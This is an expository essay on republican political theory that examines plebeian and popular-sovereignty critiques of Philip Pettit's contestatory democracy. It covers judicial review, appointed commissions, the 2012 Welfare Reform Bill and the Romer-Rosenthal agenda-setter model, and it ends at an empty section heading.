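# Plebeian and Popular-Sovereignty Critiques of Republican Contestatory Democracy

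## What contestatory democracy is and how it is meant to prevent domination

Contestatory democracy is a model of government that the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed since the late 1990s as part of republicanism, a political theory whose central value is freedom from mastery. Citizens elect the people who make the law, and they also have a standing power to contest government decisions through challenges that can get them amended or rejected. Pettit holds that these two powers, if they work well, keep the state from becoming its citizens' master. His critics doubt this because judges, experts and appointed officials sit on many of the bodies that hear the challenges, and because a citizen who wins a challenge has stopped or changed someone else's decision but has not made a law. They disagree with Pettit about whether a people is free once it can effectively challenge power, or only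 if it also makes the law it lives under. Since Pettit keeps elections, they also disagree about how much law-making a free people needs.

### Freedom as non-domination

The republican idea of freedom comes from Rome, where to be free was to have no master. Its standard example, which Pettit traces to the Romans in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, is the slave of a kindly master who has a legal right to whip him but never does. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, as Jeremy Bentham and many English-speaking philosophers after him have held, this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes another slave, who learns to please his master and so suffers less interference every year. On the non-interference view, he becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his master, even though the master could still whip him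 at any time.

Republicans conclude that the master's power takes away the slave's freedom whether or not he uses it. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) was the first full-length modern statement of this view, and his definition has changed little since. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes in your choice when they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice when they can interfere more or less at will. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets it pass at election time, so that the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. Non-domination means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you.

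"Uncontrolled" is a descriptive word here. A master who interfered only when justice called for it would still dominate, because nothing outside his own will holds him to that policy. Pettit judges whether people have enough protection by what he calls the eyeball test, which is that they should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Non-domination does not require perfect insulation from other people.

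In *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, the Brazilian philosopher Alberto Barros (2023) explains Pettit's distinction between two sources of domination. *Dominium* is the power of private persons over each other, such as employers over workers or husbands over wives. *Imperium* is the power of the state over everyone. Law can reduce *dominium*, but law needs a state, and a state taxes, forbids and punishes. A state can dominate people even when it governs lightly. The American colonies had light government before independence, yet Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that they were in servitude, because the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

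Pettit argues that interference leaves people free if they control it. In an example from his later work, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A state cannot follow every citizen's instructions in this way, because citizens want to give it different ones. Written rules do not solve the problem either, because officials keep some discretion in cases the rules do not foresee, and a legislature can always rewrite them. For the state not to dominate them, citizens who disagree with one another must therefore find a way to control it together that protects each of them.

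### Collective will and public valuation

*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) describes two competing views of that joint control. In the more familiar one, democracy is how a people asserts its collective will. Just as an autonomous person lives by her own decisions, an autonomous people gives itself its own laws. On this view, the referendum is the purest democratic instrument, and the election of representatives on a programme comes second.

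On the account Pettit prefers, the people control government so that certain reasons guide it. As citizens and parliaments argue about policy over a long period, some considerations emerge that everyone accepts as relevant and expects everyone else to accept. He calls these public reasons or public valuations, and the whole stock of them public valuation. In an argument over a new road, "it will shorten most people's journeys" counts as a public reason. So does one group's complaint that the rest can recognise as reasonable, such as that the route will make life harder for the poor or for people in remote villages. "It will raise the price of my land" does not count, and neither does an appeal to a religious ideal that only some citizens share. People may agree on which reasons count and still weigh them differently, and Pettit expects that they usually will. The shared reasons may then at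 least favour a procedure for settling the question, such as a vote among representatives, a referral to an impartial umpire, or a lottery.

He gives two reasons for preferring this picture. One is metaphysical. A collective will presupposes a collective agent, and Pettit doubts that an electorate of millions can be one. The argument behind the doubt appears at more length in Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*. Three voters each judge three connected propositions, and the majority decides each one. Pettit uses bare letters for the propositions; with a flood wall in their place, the votes might fall like this:

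| | Floods endanger the town | If they do, the town should build a wall | The town should build a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | No | No |
| Voter B | No | Yes | No |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities can contradict themselves even when every voter is consistent. For example, they may hold that a danger is real, that a real danger calls for a wall, and that there should be no wall. Christian List and Pettit proved that no procedure that mechanically settles each question by the votes on it can rule out such results for every possible pattern of votes while treating all voters and all questions even-handedly. A committee of three can notice the contradiction and think again, but a country's population cannot, because it is too large and loosely organised and its membership changes from day to day. However, the proof does not estimate how often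 real referendums contradict each other, and Pettit goes further than it allows when he compares a people that rules by plebiscite to the wind and the weather.

The other reason is that the rule of common valuation is attractive in itself, since it restates the old republican idea that government should serve the common good. Pettit offers both points in favour of the conception but says he is not defending it there. The 2002 draft simply assumes it. The choice matters because Pettit concedes that if democracy means rule by the collective will, handing decisions to appointed boards is undemocratic. He can call the practice consistent with democracy only on the common-valuation conception.

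### Two kinds of mistake

Pettit holds that public valuations, and only public valuations, should rule, so government can go wrong in two ways, which he calls false negatives and false positives. A false negative is a policy that shared public reasons support but government overlooks. A false positive is a policy that government adopts although those reasons do not support it, typically because some faction has passed off its own interest as everyone's.

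Elections are Pettit's main protection against false negatives. Parties that want votes have an incentive to look for policies that the public has reason to welcome, and the next election and the opposition in the legislature give them an incentive to carry those policies out. Pettit adds that elections do this only so far as campaign money and lobbying do not distort the competition, and he says that they routinely distort it.

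Elections are weaker against false positives, and can produce them. A majority may vote for its own interest against reasons that everyone acknowledges, or insiders with office, connections or wealth may secretly shape policy to serve their own interests. Pettit's remedy for both is contestation. Anyone who believes that a decision serves a section of society rather than the public must be able to challenge it, with some prospect of success, on the ground that public reasons do not support it, and not merely because they dislike it.

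The division of labour is looser than the two labels suggest, because protest can also correct false negatives. Pettit himself gives an example, taken from the historian Oliver MacDonagh. The state in Victorian Britain began to regulate factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children after cycles of publicised abuse and popular outrage. On MacDonagh's account, governments of the day made these changes because they feared looking deaf to public feeling, not because reforming politicians had won elections.

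### The people as author and as editor

Pettit compares the two dimensions of his model to writing and editing. Through elections, the people act collectively as the author of the laws. This authorial control is the power to make law, either directly or by choosing those who make it. Through contestation, people act individually or in groups as editors, reviewing what is published in their collective name. Editorial control is the power to have others' decisions rejected or amended. An author tries not to miss good ideas, while an editor tries to keep bad ones out of print. Pettit also likens the pair to natural selection, in which mutation supplies variants and the environment tests them.

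The comparison with a newspaper editor is most useful for explaining how people who seem to be doing nothing might still be in control. An editor controls what appears in the paper in three ways, each of which has a counterpart in politics. Suppose a city council wants to close a shopping street to cars, and residents and traders can challenge such orders before an independent tribunal.

Citizens can have *virtual control* over a decision even when they don't contest it. An editor who reads an article, finds nothing wrong and prints it unchanged shares responsibility for it, because she could have stopped it. In the same way, if the council closes the street and nobody appeals, Pettit counts the order as partly under the citizens' control, because they let it stand.

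Inhibitory control works through the expectation of a challenge. Writers who know their editor cut a dubious paragraph before they submit. Similarly, a council that expects traders to appeal against an order may add a delivery hour to it before publishing it, so that no appeal takes place.

*Interventional control* is the visible kind. For example, the editor rejects the article or sends it back for changes. Or the traders appeal, the tribunal finds that the council ignored their evidence, and the council has to amend the order.

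Citizens cause something directly only in interventional control. In the other two forms, government would have acted differently if people's views had been different, which Pettit calls counterfactual dependence. This is a reasonable notion of control, since a driver with her hands resting on the wheel controls a car that happens to be going straight. But it means that these two forms depend on interventional control. If the tribunal always sided with the council, or if an appeal cost more than a trader earns in a year, the absence of appeals would not be evidence of what people accept.

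Pettit therefore attaches conditions. His 1997 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, sets three: decision-makers must give reasons that the public can examine and debate, every person and group must have an equal opportunity to contest decisions, and impartial forums must hear objections. The 2002 paper describes what the society needs: a stock of shared reasons to argue from, a government open enough for citizens to know what it is doing and why, and enough trust between groups for each to believe that the forums will judge fairly. On trust, Pettit cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research found that people accept an adjudication when they think the process is impartial, whether or not they like the result. This supports the claim that visible impartiality produces acceptance, but it does not show that the forums are in fact impartial.

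### Hearing challenges and heading them off

Some institutions exist so that people can challenge government. Courts hear claims that government has broken the law or the constitution, tribunals hear appeals against administrative decisions, and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints about public bodies) deal with grievances that might never reach a court. Pettit also includes informal channels, such as a competitive press, demonstrations, civil disobedience, and environmental and consumer movements. He thinks such movements probably matter more as channels of contestation than elected representatives do. The formal bodies must be independent of the politicians whose decisions they review, because people would not trust a legislature to judge complaints against itself.

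Other arrangements make challenges less necessary. To avoid fighting over every article, an editor issues guidelines and asks contributors to consult her early. Pettit's political counterparts are constitutional limits, consultation and arm's-length appointments. A constitution can bar government in advance from acts that citizens would certainly contest, and with good reason. Consultation lets people object while a proposal is still a draft. Where elected politicians would be tempted to decide for their own advantage, an arm's-length appointment gives the decision to someone they cannot direct from day to day, such as an auditor or a statistician.

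Both kinds of arrangement involve what Pettit calls depoliticization, moving a decision from elected representatives to bodies that work at arm's length from them. They differ in who exercises editorial control. A resident who takes the council to a tribunal does so herself, but an official does it when a constitutional court strikes down a type of law the constitution forbids, or when an independent statistician publishes an unwelcome figure. Pettit still credits the result to the people's editorial power, arguing that the officials' work spares people challenges they would otherwise have had to bring, and would have won.

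### How much work elections do

In Pettit's model, citizens contest laws made by the parliaments they elect, and he expects those parliaments to keep ultimate, though distant, control over many of the appointed bodies to which they delegate decisions. The parliamentary opposition has both an electoral and a contestatory role, since it offers voters another programme and examines the government's measures for signs of sectional interest.

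Pettit prefers elected representatives to regular referendums because of what contestation requires. People can challenge a decision by argument only if whoever made it claims to act on reasons and can be held to account when those reasons fail. A governing party in the British system has to keep its policies roughly consistent or face ridicule at the polls. The American Congress lacks that party discipline, but the Supreme Court reads its statutes as though a single rational mind had written them, so Congress has an incentive not to leave the Court too much room for interpretation. A series of referendums has no such decision-maker to hold to account, so Pettit would allow referendums only occasionally.

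Still, Pettit does not weigh the two dimensions equally. He defends elections because they help to discover and deliver policies that public reasons support, and he gives no separate weight to the act of making law together. Barros describes the citizen's role in the model as indirect and positive in elections but direct and negative in contestation, and finds that Pettit most values the control that people exercise individually, as editors. More recently, Pettit (2024) has urged his audience to "avoid privileging election" when they count the ways in which citizens control government, though his 2026 paper again relies on elections and contestation together to limit the state's discretion. His texts therefore give grounds for objecting that he gives electoral law-making too small a role or the wrong justification, but not that he abolishes it.

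### Popular sovereignty and the plebeians

Popular sovereignty is the principle that the people are the ultimate makers of the law they live under. Pettit is wary of one version of it, which he calls democratic absolutism and traces to Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes. They argued, in an age of religious war, that a state needs a single sovereign above the law. Later thinkers kept this idea but made the people the sovereign, so that democracy came to mean a collective people imposing its will. Pettit contrasts this with an older republican usage in which the people were sovereign in two capacities. They sponsored what government did, and they could also hold it to account, in the last resort by taking up arms. John Locke's two legal images, of a people who contract with their government and of a people for whom government acts as trustee, fit these two capacities. On this view contestation is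 part of popular sovereignty, whereas someone who defends the principle as defined above can accept it as at most a supplement to making the law.

The word plebeian also comes from Rome, where the plebs were the citizens outside the old patrician families. Political theorists now use it for ordinary citizens as a group distinct from the wealthy and powerful. The Roman plebs had their own officers, the tribunes, who could veto public measures, and Pettit claims them as ancestors of his model. In his account, the consuls acted as authors who carried government forward, while the senate and the tribunes acted as editors who checked them. He gives the senate and the tribunes the same editorial role, although the senate belonged to the aristocracy and the tribunes to the people whom the aristocracy ruled.

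Critics argue along two main lines, one based on popular sovereignty and the other on the interests of the plebeians. Nadia Urbinati takes the first, arguing that citizens are free only if they share equally, through their votes, in authoring the law. According to Barros, she sees Pettit's separation of deliberation from decision as akin to the antidemocratic tradition. John McCormick takes the second with his "Machiavellian democracy", which Stuart White (2014) places beside Pettit's theory among republican conceptions of democracy. McCormick argues that the rich will dominate both elected and appointed bodies unless ordinary citizens hold offices from which the rich are excluded.

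## Courts, commissions and boards as judges of citizens' challenges

Pettit counts people as controlling decisions they never challenge if they could have challenged them with some prospect of success. His account therefore depends heavily on what happens to people who do bring challenges. In *The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review*, the legal scholar Tom Hickey (2018) uses the example of Duncan Lustig-Prean, a naval officer who lost his post under Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces and took the government to court. He relied on judicial review, the power of judges to decide whether official acts are lawful and, in some countries, to strike down laws that parliaments have passed.

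Lustig-Prean could sue because the ban had harmed him personally. English judges rejected his claim in 1995 because they did not think the ban was bad enough to count as irrational. He then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applied a more demanding standard called proportionality. It requires a government that restricts someone's rights to name a legitimate aim and show that the restriction is necessary to achieve it. Hickey presumes that the ban also had motives that no minister would avow in public. In court, the government had to defend the ban on grounds of "operational effectiveness" and military morale, and its case lost plausibility once it had to show that these required a blanket ban.

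The Strasbourg judges ruled against Britain in 1999. They could declare that it had violated the officer's rights and award compensation, but they could not repeal the ban, which the government lifted in 2000. British voters had only a remote role in choosing these judges, because an assembly of national parliamentarians elects them from governments' nominees.

Lustig-Prean lost in one court and won in another on the same facts because the courts asked different questions. A right to challenge decisions may therefore be worth little if the judges apply an undemanding standard.

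Hickey assesses such outcomes by what Pettit calls the tough luck test. The process should take people's values into account, so that those who lose a political argument can put their defeat down to tough luck and have no reason to see a hostile will behind it. Jews in Germany in the 1930s could not see the laws against them that way. The test leaves legislators a lot of room. Hickey would let them choose any of twenty options for regulating religious dress in public places, as long as each one fits some plausible view of the public interest. The judges' task is to guard against egregiously bad answers.

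### Pettit's case for depoliticization

Pettit justifies moving some decisions to arm's-length bodies with the legal maxim *nemo judex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause). Politicians may sincerely want the common good, but they also want to be re-elected, and some decisions directly affect their chances.

Drawing electoral boundaries is an obvious case, since legislators who draw their own constituencies are choosing their own voters. Many countries have given the job to electoral commissions, which parliament ultimately controls but does not direct. The commissioners must justify their decisions under strict guidelines that all parties have had to accept, and they face an outcry if they can't. Pettit adds that this saves politicians many fruitless battles. He gives a similar reason for making central banks independent, which is that governments would be tempted to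 set interest rates with the next election in mind.

Pettit would extend the idea to spending in marginal seats, the constituencies that could change hands at the next election. If a government can build a hospital in either of two towns, and only one is in a marginal seat, he sees little or no hope that the common good alone will guide its choice. He suggests that a commission might have to review and approve spending above a certain amount in these constituencies, though he does not say who should sit on it. This goes much further than drawing boundaries, because it would let appointed officials block an elected government's spending.

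Pettit worries that politicians can gain by stirring up voters' passions about criminal sentencing. When a system works well and gives most offenders community service, someone who received a light sentence will still, sooner or later, commit a horrific crime that a prison term would have prevented. A politician who denounces the system can then count on help from newspapers and television, even if harsher sentencing would cost more and do nothing to reduce crime.

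Pettit thinks something like this happened in the American presidential campaign of 1988. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, had kept sentencing relatively light, and the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. Willie Horton, a prisoner on temporary release under a state programme, committed a terrible crime. George Bush used it to attack Dukakis, whom opponents could then present as soft on crime. Pettit thinks that Dukakis arguably lost the initiative in the election as a result, and that politicians elsewhere learned never to let a rival express more horror at crime than they did. He would have parliament appoint a commission of experts, representatives of different bodies of opinion, and representatives of the people as a whole. It would write sentencing guidelines and judge any changes by their overall advantages and disadvantages.

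The maxim that no one should judge their own cause supports the boundary commission better than the sentencing commission. A politician who draws his own constituency has a private interest in the result. Voters who want longer sentences after a terrible crime may misjudge the risk, but they are judging a public question that concerns all of them. The politicians who exploit their anger do have a private interest, but Pettit needs a further premise to justify overriding the voters as well, namely that popular feeling about crime is a poor guide to the common good. He may be right, but he credits his account of how outrage drives sentencing to MacDonagh, who found a similar cycle behind the Victorian factory laws. If outrage sometimes produces good laws and sometimes bad ones, someone has to decide which laws are good, and Pettit would give much of that decision to appointed commissioners.

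One of Pettit's proposals relies on randomly chosen citizens instead of experts. When a government has to decide where to put a prison or an airport, the few people who would lose a lot usually organise better than the many who would each gain a little. Pettit's remedy is the deliberative opinion poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which perhaps three hundred citizens study and discuss a question before pollsters ask for their opinions. However, the government only learns from the poll what informed citizens think, while a commission could write guidelines or hold up spending.

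### The charge of aristocratic bias

According to White's *What Kind of Democracy Should We Want?* (2014), John McCormick argues that Pettit is so worried about tyrannical majorities that he adopts checks and balances that make his republic strongly aristocratic. The dispute is partly about Machiavelli, whom Pettit claims for his tradition. Robert Jubb's openDemocracy article *Which republicanism are we talking about?* explains that McCormick reads Machiavelli as seeing the ambition of the nobles as the main danger to a republic and looking for ways to empower ordinary people against them. If that is right, a republican should be slow to entrust liberty to supreme courts and central banks.

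Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, finds a distrust of common people throughout the tradition that Pettit draws on. Cicero wanted the senate to be master of public deliberation. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, wanted "a good aristocracy" to manage debate. Several drafters of the 1787 US Constitution complained of an excess of democracy in the states, where elected legislatures had passed debt and tax relief. This history does not refute Pettit, who wants everyone to share equally in controlling government. Axtmann's argument about Pettit's view of appointed officials today is stronger.

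Pettit calls officials such as judges, auditors and central bankers indicative representatives, because their decisions are supposed to indicate what people would decide themselves if they had the relevant information and expertise. Elected deputies, by contrast, represent people by responding to what they want. Pettit accepts that indicative representatives will not be particularly responsive to popular demands, and he relies on tight constraints and precise briefs to keep their decisions in line with what people would approve.

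Senior judges and economists do not resemble the population, so they cannot indicate what it would think in the way a random sample can. The philosopher David Estlund objected to rule by experts on the grounds that any group chosen for its knowledge or training will also differ from everyone else in other ways that may bias its decisions. Grygieńć (2023) applies this objection to Pettit's courts in *Od dominacji do kontestacji (i z powrotem?)*. A precise brief reduces this danger when the task is narrow. An auditor's social background has little effect on how they check whether figures add up, but a sentencing commissioner's background may affect how they weigh the harm of a burglary against a year in prison.

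Axtmann overstates his case at one point. He quotes Frank Lovett and Pettit as saying that questions about welfare payments and taxes call for empirical study, and he inserts an explanation that expert bodies must resolve them. Lovett and Pettit do not say this in the quoted passage, and a parliament can use empirical studies too.

Jubb tests the charge against history. He writes in openDemocracy that for more than 150 years the US Supreme Court went along with slavery and then with Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the South, and that it was Congress that passed the Civil Rights and Voting Rights Acts. Britain's much less restrained parliament, he adds, abolished slavery earlier, partly because of a mass campaign. But he omits that the Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, ten years before the Civil Rights Act, and that Congress had itself passed laws for capturing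 fugitive slaves.

The history shows that independent judges can fail the people whom a theory of non-domination should protect first, but not how often courts side with the powerful or whether legislatures generally do better. Finding out would require comparing many rulings with the preferences of the public and of the wealthy. Lustig-Prean's victory doesn't establish a general tendency either, because Hickey chose it to illustrate how courts can help.

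Access to the courts is also unequal. Axtmann cites research showing that people without much money or education are less likely to take part in politics, and even less likely to have organised interests speak for them. He concludes that the power to contest is unequal too. According to Grygieńć, Pettit responds by giving social movements a larger role, since they have knowledge and strength that individuals often lack. That would help people whose cause already has a movement.

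### Whether judges should have the last word

Richard Bellamy and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron object to judicial review on grounds that would apply even if judges had no social bias. Reasonable people disagree about abortion or religious dress, and judges disagree about them for the same reasons as everyone else. Hickey accepts this and agrees that nobody can defend judicial review by claiming that judges are better at finding the right answer.

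Bellamy (2007) draws on the same republican tradition as Pettit but reaches the opposite conclusion about courts. He argues that competitive elections and majority rule are enough to protect rights, and protect them better than judges do. Politicians have an incentive to treat people with equal concern because they need their votes. Judges have no such incentive, so Bellamy regards their power to review legislation on grounds of rights as a form of arbitrary rule. He also thinks this power favours privileged minorities.

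Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost a dispute about rights. She asks why these particular people should decide, and why they should decide by this procedure. If she lost in a legislature, she can be told that she had an equal vote in choosing its members, and that majority voting among them gives each opinion equal weight. Neither answer is available if she lost by five votes to four in the US Supreme Court. An elected president and Senate choose the justices, but this gives the justices much weaker electoral credentials than legislators have. The justices also decide by majority vote, but they do not represent anyone, so the usual argument for giving each vote equal weight does not apply to them.

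However, Waldron limits his argument to societies whose elections and legislatures are in reasonably good order and whose members mostly take rights seriously. Pettit's case for courts and commissions starts from the ways real politics fails to meet these conditions. So the two disagree partly about how badly existing legislatures work. Bellamy's objection is harder for Pettit to meet, because Bellamy claims that ordinary democratic competition works better than courts and commissions.

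Hickey replies that judicial review can be valuable even if judges are no wiser than anyone else, because its procedure makes a government justify a law to the person it burdens most, and over time this encourages everyone to argue from considerations others can accept. In a later rejoinder to Bellamy, Hickey denies that this argument has judges imposing their own view of the best outcome. But the judges in Strasbourg had to decide that military morale did not justify the ban, and that was a judgment about a right. Finding the government's reasons inadequate is a narrower judgment than choosing the best policy, but reasonable people can disagree about it too.

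Hickey thinks that republican theory at least tolerates courts with the final say over legislation, but his own example does not require such a court. The Strasbourg court made the government explain itself and then left Britain to change the policy. A court that could require public reasons and send a law back to parliament would have many of the advantages Hickey describes. It might have less effect, since ministers may take more trouble over a ruling that binds them, as the Strasbourg ruling bound Britain under international law. But a binding duty to reconsider a law is still different from a power to strike it down permanently.

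### Impartial judgment and political judgment

Nadia Urbinati's objection covers commissions as well as courts. In *Unpolitical Democracy*, Urbinati (2010) criticises philosophers who support democracy but are dissatisfied with it because they think partisan politics erodes independent and impartial judgment. She argues that they use deliberation strategically, as an antidote to democratic procedures. Pettit's sentencing commission is a good example, because deliberation there becomes a reason for keeping the decision away from the people's representatives, when it could simply mean that citizens and their representatives argue before they vote.

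Urbinati also objects that these philosophers have a negative conception of democracy and that they reduce political judgment to a kind of judgment suited to justice. A judge should be impartial between the parties to a lawsuit, but a voter choosing between lower taxes and more nurses may reasonably take a side without failing at her task.

This objection has little force against boundary commissions, since a party's wish to win more seats is not a reason anyone else should accept. It has more force against appointed control of sentencing or interest rates. Higher rates, for example, help savers and hurt borrowers, and there may be no impartial answer to how much each should bear. On Grygieńć's account, Bellamy goes further and thinks that depoliticization is impossible, because the members of any institution bring their society's feelings and convictions with them, and that attempting it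 only makes decisions less democratic. That is too strong as a general claim, because commissioners who gain nothing from an electoral map, though not perfectly impartial, are more impartial than the politicians whose seats depend on it.

### Can anyone contest the judges?

Judges and commissioners can also dominate people if nobody controls their power. Grygieńć asks whether a mixed system removes domination or only spreads it among voters, representatives and judges, and he finds no final answer in Pettit's work. Jubb asks in openDemocracy who rules when a democratic majority is blocked, since those who block it must be a minority. The maxim that no one should judge their own cause raises the same difficulty, because a supreme court usually has to rule on the limits of its own power.

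Pettit's first line of defence is that parliament keeps ultimate, arm's-length control over commissions. This works well for electoral boundaries, because a governing party that wanted to draw the map itself would have to take the power back openly, giving the opposition every reason to protest. It works less well for sentencing. After another case like Horton's, a government might win support by throwing out the commission's guidelines, especially from the voters whose anger the commission was meant to resist. A commission that parliament can easily overrule may fail when it is most needed, but if parliament can't easily overrule it, citizens have little control over the commissioners. A commission could still do some good by forcing a delay and publishing the evidence, though it would then be more an adviser than a judge.

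Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, a seminar handout, objects that having citizens elect judges might give the judges motives that conflict with their role. A judge who faces an election next month has a reason to be harsh with an unpopular defendant. But appointed judges may have conflicting motives too, if they want promotion or share the political aims of the president who chose them. Pettit's safeguards are transparent appointment procedures, defined briefs and suitable checks. A precise brief is easier to write for a statistician than for a constitutional court, which has to interpret general phrases about rights that citizens understand differently.

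His most general answer is that no single body should rule. In what he calls a polycentric system, citizens influence government through many channels, including elections, courts, regulators, the press, protest and citizens' assemblies. The constitution can also be changed, ideally by a supermajority that brings together conflicting sections of society, so that no one group can capture it. This is a reasonable reply to Jubb, because no minority simply replaces the majority as ruler. It is less helpful to someone who has lost in a constitutional court. She can campaign to amend the constitution, but, as Waldron points out, she then needs far more than a majority to undo a decision that a bare majority of the judges may have made.

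Many independent centres of power can also make it hard to change anything. Grygieńć notes that Pettit rejects vetoes for affected groups because they would entrench the status quo. Giving several appointed bodies the power to block a reform creates a similar problem, unless parliament can overrule them or they can only require it to reconsider. The case for depoliticization is therefore strongest for bodies like boundary commissions, which have narrow tasks and which parliament can reform or abolish by ordinary statute, and weakest for a constitutional court with wide powers and the final say.

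### The Welfare Reform Bill of 2012

In January 2012 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, was considering the coalition government's Welfare Reform Bill. A network of sick and disabled people had written a report, *Responsible Reform*, about the government's planned changes to a benefit called Disability Living Allowance, and campaigners publicised it on Twitter and elsewhere with the slogan "I am Spartacus". The Lords voted for several significant amendments, and White thinks they were arguably responding partly to the campaign.

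When the bill went back to the elected House of Commons, the government invoked financial privilege, a doctrine that gives the Commons priority over the Lords on public money. Claiming that this entitled it to ignore the amendments, the government used its majority to force the bill through. People disagreed about whether this was an unusually broad use of the doctrine, but White thinks it matters more that the Commons could ignore the Lords at all. The campaigners had won the argument in the chamber where they had a chance to make it, and the government was under no pressure to respond to their reasons.

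The case supports Pettit's claim that elections alone do not give people enough control. The amendments may have been mistaken, since paying for one benefit takes money from elsewhere, and losing a vote does not by itself show that the campaigners were dominated. But a defeat is hard to accept as tough luck if the winning side relies on a rule about who may decide and doesn't have to answer the losers' arguments.

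Bellamy and Waldron could see the same events as a democracy working properly. Voters could remove the members of the Commons who supported the bill, but not any of the peers. Waldron says people often turn to courts when they want their opinions to have more weight than electoral politics would give them, and one could say the same of campaigners who turn to the Lords. But his own account of majority tyranny complicates the case, because he thinks we should be most concerned when the people who lose a vote are also those whose rights are at stake. Disabled people who relied on the benefit were a minority, and most of those who voted to change it would probably never need it.

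The case is awkward for McCormick because the more aristocratic chamber sided with people on disability benefits and the elected chamber overruled it. But one example does not refute a claim about a general tendency, and the case also supports him, because the campaigners had no power of their own and had to persuade peers they had not chosen. This kind of dependence is why McCormick wants ordinary citizens to hold offices with their own powers.

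Parliament could have met part of Pettit's complaint with a modest reform, requiring the government to answer each amendment on its merits before the Commons voted to reject it. The campaigners might still have lost, but they would have received reasons they could challenge, and elected politicians, rather than the Lords, would have kept the final decision.

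## The power to object without the power to propose

When ministers proposed changing Disability Living Allowance in the Welfare Reform Bill, campaigners had a text to oppose, a timetable and a chamber that could vote for amendments. If the benefit had never existed, and no minister had wanted to create it, sick and disabled people would have had no bill to amend. They would have needed agenda power, the power to decide which proposals come up for a decision. Editorial control does not include this power, because challengers have to wait until somebody else proposes a policy.

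Pettit relies mainly on elections to supply policies that are missing. In his 2025 handout, he divides citizens' means of control into contestatory devices, for challenging decisions, and selectional devices, for choosing who makes them. Neither category includes drafting a law and bringing it to a vote. Axtmann makes a broader complaint of the same kind, that Pettit's theory no longer has a place for "the people" as an actor who could transform anything.

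Protest can narrow the gap between objecting and proposing by pushing a government into acting, as it did over the Victorian factories. Courts can narrow it too, by hearing complaints about inaction where the law imposes a duty to act. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. But the court left the choice of measures to Switzerland, and the Swiss parliament soon declared that the country was already doing enough. Even a successful court challenge only raises a subject, and officials still write the proposal. Most complaints about missing policies don't get even that far, because nobody has a legal right to a new railway or a shorter working week.

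### Eight or nothing

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a simple economic model of what happens when one side makes all the proposals. The setting is American towns and school districts where officials draw up a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's figure. The model assumes that the officials, called the "agenda setter", want to spend as much as they can. They need not be greedy, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

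Suppose spending can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the status quo is 0. The median citizen, whose preferred amount falls in the middle of all citizens' preferences, wants 4. The officials want 10. Each citizen votes for whichever option is closer to the amount she prefers.

If the officials propose 10, the median citizen votes no, because 10 is six steps from her ideal of 4 and the status quo of 0 is only four steps from it. Everyone who wants less than she does also votes no, so the proposal fails. If the officials propose 8, both options are four steps from her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, and everyone who wants more than 4 prefers 8 to 0, so the proposal passes and the officials get 8. If indifferent voters voted no instead, a proposal of 7.9 would still pass.

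If citizens can also make proposals, the result is 4. Somebody proposes 4, and no rival proposal can beat it, because the median citizen and everyone on the opposite side of her from the rival will vote for 4.

Without a vote, the officials would have chosen 10. The power to reject brings the result down from 10 to 8, and the power to propose brings it down from 8 to 4. At 8, the median citizen is as badly off as she would be with no policy. Her veto keeps her from ending up worse off than under the status quo, but the officials capture everything she might have gained from a change.

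How much they can take depends on what happens if she says no. Where the status quo *q* is below the median citizen's ideal *m*, the highest proposal that passes is 2*m* − *q*:

| Status quo | Highest proposal that passes when the median citizen wants 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | None, so spending stays at 4 |

The worse the status quo, the more spending officials can get voters to approve. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The more decrepit the bridge, the more expensive the replacement voters will accept, and if it is bad enough, they will approve one that every voter thinks is too expensive. Requiring consent for more of the spending can also leave voters with less control. Officials who may spend 3 without asking can get voters to accept a budget of at most 5, whereas officials who must ask for all of it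 can get 8.

If the officials want spending of 0, the veto has no effect. They make no proposal, so citizens have nothing to reject, and spending stays at 0 whether the median citizen wants 4 or 9.

Adding a further veto can help or hurt citizens, depending on who makes the proposals. A second chamber whose members want 1 will accept nothing above 2. It would lower the outcome from 8 to 2 if officials make the proposals, which the median citizen would prefer, but from 4 to 2 if citizens make them, which she would like less. Pettit defends the dispersal of power against the criticism that it creates too many veto points, and on this model he is right that extra vetoes need not harm the public.

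The model covers only a single vote in which everyone turns out and officials know exactly what voters want. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But it yields a testable prediction. Oregon school districts needed voter approval only for spending above an amount derived from their 1916 budgets. A district that had been frugal in 1916 therefore faced a worse fallback sixty years later and, if the model is right, should have ended up spending more. The two economists' later work on Oregon broadly supported this prediction.

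### Reasons, amendments and elections

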